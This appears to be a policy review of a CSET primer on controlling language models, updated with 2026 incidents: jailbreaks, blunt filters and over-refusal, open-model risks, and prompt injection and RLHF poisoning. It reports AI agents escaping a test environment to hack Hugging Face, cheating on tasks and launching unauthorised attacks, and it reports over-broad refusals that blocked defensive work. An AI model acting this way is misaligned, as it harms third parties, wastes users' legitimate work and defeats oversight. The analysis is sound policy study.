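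FAR.AI calls the result a floor, and testing of GPT-5.6 supports this. The UK Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reports that it reproduced those attacks and acted against them. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a model could pass the test and still be jailbroken by a more persistent expert.

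### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

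The administration feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. How serious this was remains disputed. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

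Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Everyone involved could agree that a safeguard had failed, but they disputed how badly and had no shared way of describing the severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar criteria and a standing government process for applying them.

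Anthropic also made Fable 5's restrictions deliberately blunt, launching it with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI, an independent tester, counted such refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a test of graduate-level science, though, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so a small average drop can obscure a very large one for people who work in a blocked subject.

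By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. So developers can make a filter more precise after release, at least in a subject where they can draw a fairly clear boundary. Gleave doubts that wide margins can work for cybersecurity, because malicious code often looks much like ordinary system software.

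### Open models

Ji and colleagues warn that people who modify open models may weaken the safeguards. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning can do this even when the user does not intend it. Ji and colleagues add that companies running their own services have the money and the commercial motive to maintain safeguards, and that developers in other countries, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, may want different ones. But they also note that open models are valuable to outside researchers and that the most capable private models are difficult to control.

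The case against open models has become stronger. Davies reports that models with downloadable weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one. The UK Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones in capability by only four to eight months. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a company guards well today could appear in an open model within a year. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is one of the few protections that stay with a model after someone downloads it.

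There is also new evidence on the other side. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave says OpenAI had to use an open model to investigate because the closed models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so those models refused to help with the defensive analysis.

Private models are not always better protected as released. In August 2026, F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, ranked an open Nvidia model fifth for resistance to attack, just behind four from Anthropic. The private Grok 4.5 came last, far below the previous version. Such rankings don't cover what happens after someone modifies the open model, which was the primer's main concern.

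### What outsiders can see

By one measure, companies have become less open since Ji and colleagues complained about how little they published. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates major developers on what they disclose, was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new criteria, such as those on usage data and monitoring, and from the inclusion of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The 13 companies fell into three clusters, with typical scores of about 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025).

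The Index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor safeguard. Outsiders have made more progress by testing safeguards themselves. The UK Institute and FAR.AI can now estimate how much effort it takes to break a leading model's safeguards, which hardly anyone could do publicly in 2023. But they can't easily measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests in real use, because that requires access to users' traffic. The figures of 0.05% and 85% both come from Anthropic.

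Outsiders also can't test a filter they don't know about. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some independent evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and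 ask for delays. Such access goes well beyond anything the primer describes, but it depends on the companies' consent, and most researchers still have to rely on what the selected evaluators publish.

### From text to actions

The primer covers text that a person asks for and then reads. Many models now also run programs, send messages and change files, and can do harm that no user requested. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

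Evaluators had seen related behaviour in other OpenAI models. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

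Input filters are little help with agents, since the user's request may be innocent. An output filter can miss the harm too, because it checks the final answer and the damage happened several steps earlier. Developers instead have to limit which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, and check its actions while it works. The primer discusses monitoring by moderators and users who flag bad text, but not this kind of supervision. According to Gleave, OpenAI's own monitoring did not catch the agent that hacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed first.

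## How the primer was received

Searches of the web and research databases by title, authors and identifier found only one outside work that cites the primer, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and one blog post from CSET itself. They found no reviews or rebuttals.

Such searches miss many citations because they don't cover every reference list and are a poor way to search the records of Congress or other countries' parliaments. Policymakers who read the twelve pages before a meeting, and people who attend CSET's briefings, also have no reason to cite the primer. The shortage of citations therefore doesn't mean that few people read it. But there is no known document in which an official credits it with changing a decision.

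### Listings and a similar article

The Digital Government Hub, an online library of resources on government technology, has an entry for the primer titled *Controlling Large Language Models*. The entry summarises the four groups of techniques in a few lines and offers no opinion of them. It looks like routine cataloguing, since the hub also lists another CSET explainer, on the difference between generative AI and LLMs.

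An article on AI guardrails from the Federalist Society, an American organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists five ways to shape a chatbot's answers: hidden instructions, output filters, a biased choice of training data, giving some of that data extra weight, and changing what the model gets rewarded for. The article doesn't mention CSET or the primer. Some of these methods also appear in the primer, but anyone who worked through how developers build a chatbot would arrive at a similar list. The author also believes that changing the reward means retraining the whole model. A reader of the primer would be unlikely to write this, since Ji and colleagues describe RLHF as something developers do after pre-training.

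The article's author wants companies to tell the public how they shape a chatbot's answers, but concedes that people can get around a guardrail more easily once they know what it is. Ji and colleagues regret that outsiders know so little about how well controls work, but their primer doesn't discuss the risks of telling them.

### The UNIDIR primer

Ioana Puscas's *Large Language Models and International Security*, which UNIDIR published in November 2024, makes the fullest known use of the primer. Puscas wrote the report mainly for diplomats and policymakers. Its first half explains how LLMs work, and its second covers military uses, such as planning and wargames, and misuse for biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

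Four of her footnotes cite the CSET primer, all in the first half. They concern the size of training datasets, fine-tuning in general, instruction tuning, and the use of RLHF to build human preferences into a model. For fine-tuning and instruction tuning she also cites an encyclopedia article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, so the primer is her sole source only for the other two.

Puscas uses the primer for basic explanations but relies on other sources for the subjects on which Ji and colleagues argue a case. Her section on open models draws on a different CSET paper and on interviews, and her account of jailbreaks cites IBM, a security company and a long academic survey. Like the primer, she concludes that a model with no vulnerabilities is extremely unlikely, but she credits this to an interview with the researcher Gitta Kutyniok. Agreement based on a different source would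 normally count for more than a citation, but this counts for somewhat less because Jessica Ji was one of three people who reviewed Puscas's text. The bibliography also contains seven CSET publications, including one that Lohn co-wrote in 2021, which suggests that Puscas relied more on CSET's work in general than on this primer.

Puscas also describes two kinds of attack that the primer doesn't cover. In a poisoning attack on RLHF, one or more of the people ranking a model's answers deliberately rank them wrongly so that the reward model learns to favour harmful text. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat malicious instructions as legitimate, and may do so by hiding them in a web page or document that the model reads for someone else.

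Indirect prompt injection makes the user the victim, so it doesn't fit the primer's account of misuse, in which the user tries to defeat the safeguards. An input filter that checks only what the user typed won't catch instructions an attacker has placed in a web page, and an agent that reads many pages has many chances to encounter them.

### The figure of hundreds of terabytes

Puscas takes several claims from the primer, including that pre-training an LLM often requires hundreds of terabytes of data. Ji and colleagues took this figure from an April 2023 *Washington Post* article. Puscas cites only the primer for it, so her text doesn't provide a second estimate.

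It is possible to check the order of magnitude. Puscas mentions an open dataset from the company Together AI, released in October 2023, that contains 30 trillion tokens. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, which gives

30 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes = 120 terabytes

The figure is therefore about right for a very large dataset of that time, but the word "often" is harder to defend. The primer's preceding note cites the Pile, a well-known public dataset of 800 gigabytes, which is 150 times smaller. A developer would need about 50 trillion tokens to reach even 200 terabytes of plain text.

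The estimate may fit raw web pages better than the cleaned text a model learns from. Puscas writes that a September 2024 web crawl collected 2.8 billion pages. If the average page took up 100 kilobytes, including code, the crawl would total 280 terabytes, and developers would discard much of that before training. Neither primer specifies whether the estimate is for data before or after cleaning.

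Puscas also explains the figure differently from Ji and colleagues, who write that even developers lack a full view of their data because there is so much of it. She writes that the composition of the datasets remains largely unknown "simply due to the volume". This leaves out secrecy, although companies could tell the public much more than they do about where their data comes from. A diplomat who read only her version might conclude that disclosure rules would be pointless because companies have nothing to disclose.

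### CSET's own follow-up

Three months after the primer, CSET published *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* (2024), by Thomas Woodside and Helen Toner, the second of three blog posts on LLMs. It covers fine-tuning more fully than the primer does and refers readers to the primer for input and output filters. Toner had given feedback on the primer, so a colleague's reference to it is little evidence of what outsiders thought.

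Ji and colleagues explain what a reward model does but say little about why developers need one. Woodside and Toner begin with tasks that don't require one. In the board game Go, a program can check who won. In drone racing, a developer can write a rule that rewards the drone for approaching the next gate quickly while keeping it in view. Nobody can write a comparable rule for following instructions and avoiding harmful outputs, because the program would have to recognise harm in any sentence on any subject. A reward model lets developers train on the judgements of people who can recognise good behaviour, whom they have to find, instead of defining that behaviour in code.

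The people who rate a model's outputs in RLHF needn't be able to do the task well themselves, so RLHF can sometimes produce a model that does it better than they can. Woodside and Toner say supervised fine-tuning can't do this, because a model that learns to imitate people's answers also imitates their mistakes.

The advantage shrinks as models take on longer documents, because checking a summary of a very long report requires reading the report. Some developers hope other models will be able to do this checking. Woodside and Toner are wary of this because researchers don't fully understand the effects of these increasingly circular arrangements.

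Woodside and Toner's most useful addition is their conclusion that fine-tuning stops a model from showing harmful abilities in most circumstances but doesn't remove them. A short prompt can't teach a model much chemistry, so a model that gives detailed chemical instructions after a jailbreak must already have had most of the knowledge.

The primer mentions both jailbreaks and accidental damage to safeguards, but it does not conclude that a model trained to refuse can still contain dangerous knowledge. This matters most for open models, which anyone can fine-tune further. A policymaker would want to know whether the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data or only taught the model to refuse. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments later supported this distinction.

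Woodside and Toner also give a better example of a blunt control than the user's complaint about Bing Chat in the primer. After an update in late 2023, ChatGPT appeared to become "lazier" and refused long tasks more often, until a later update seemed to fix the problem. This is still an anecdote, but like the sledgehammer comparison, it concerns an unwanted effect on ordinary work.

They disagree slightly with the primer's description of LLMs as probability-calculating machines, or at least with what a reader might take from it. A fine-tuned model still assigns a probability to every possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities also reflect which answers earned a high reward, so they no longer estimate how internet text would continue.

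### What the authors have said since

Ji and Lohn still write and speak about controlling AI, now mostly in connection with hacking. According to CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Ji spoke to *MIT Technology Review* about a system OpenAI built to find weaknesses in language models by attacking them. The system automates the red-teaming that the primer describes.

Ji and Lohn returned to the subject most directly in a July 2026 op-ed for CyberScoop, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create*. The US government had recently imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Ji and Lohn argue that such restrictions can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up. OpenAI was already close behind, and the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Early research suggested that GLM-5.2 might match the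 leading American models at cybersecurity.

They conclude that the only lasting answer is better defence, led by the federal government. They want it to measure how exposed American systems are, test how those systems perform under attack, and shorten their recovery time. AI companies can find flaws in software and write patches, but installing the patches without breaking anything is harder, especially in power, water and other critical systems that are short of staff and have to run continuously.

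Ji argued against restrictions more bluntly in the Nexus Podcast episode *Jessica Ji on Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity*, recorded the same summer. She called blocking one model after another "whack-a-mole" and objected that nobody had clearly defined how powerful a model must be before the government blocks it. She also thinks export controls become less effective if a government uses them too often.

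Much of this continues the primer's argument. Ji and colleagues warned in 2023 that safeguards were struggling to keep up with capabilities, and that developers abroad with different ideas about guardrails were releasing strong open models. Ji's complaint in the podcast that the government depended on Anthropic for information about Mythos also resembles the primer's point that outsiders can't see how well controls work.

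But the op-ed goes further than the primer, which dealt with what a model writes and made no recommendations. Ji and Lohn now make firm recommendations and address who may use a model, which an export control can restrict regardless of how well the model's filters work. They also describe controlling AI as "nearly impossible" while foreign companies compete to release powerful models. The primer said only that control was imperfect and uneven.

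The strength of the op-ed's argument depends on how useful a delay would be. Ji said in the podcast that people often estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best private ones. She considers it an open question how long that gap is, or whether it exists at all, and she doubts that defenders can finish their work that quickly. A supporter of restrictions could reply that a few months would still be enough to patch the most important systems. The op-ed doesn't address this point, and a temporary measure can help if somebody uses the time.

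The argument also works better for hacking than for the primer's other subjects. People can repair software before an attacker reaches it, but they have no comparable fix for belief in false medical advice, and defending a population against a new disease is much harder than updating software. Ji and Lohn limit their claim to cyber threats, so their op-ed is not a judgment on safeguards in general.

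Ji's comments on the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face depart further from the primer. She compared the agent to a student who breaks out of a locked exam room and then into another building to look for the answer key. OpenAI had reduced the agent's safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about how well those safeguards work, but nobody had asked the agent to attack another company. Ji said one of the main threat models for AI and cybersecurity had been a person misusing a system, and she was unsure how well this carried over to agents. The Hugging Face attack fits none of the primer's three reasons for control, which are false information, biased or toxic text, and malicious users.

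She also recalled an older OpenAI system that was supposed to finish a video game race but instead went round in circles collecting points. This is an example of the badly designed feedback that the primer warns about.

Ji said in the same interview that policymakers now know much more about AI's uses in attack and defence than they did a few years ago, when a lot of the work was "basic education". The primer was education of this kind, although it covered language models more broadly. She didn't mention it, and officials have learned from many other sources since 2023, including the incidents.
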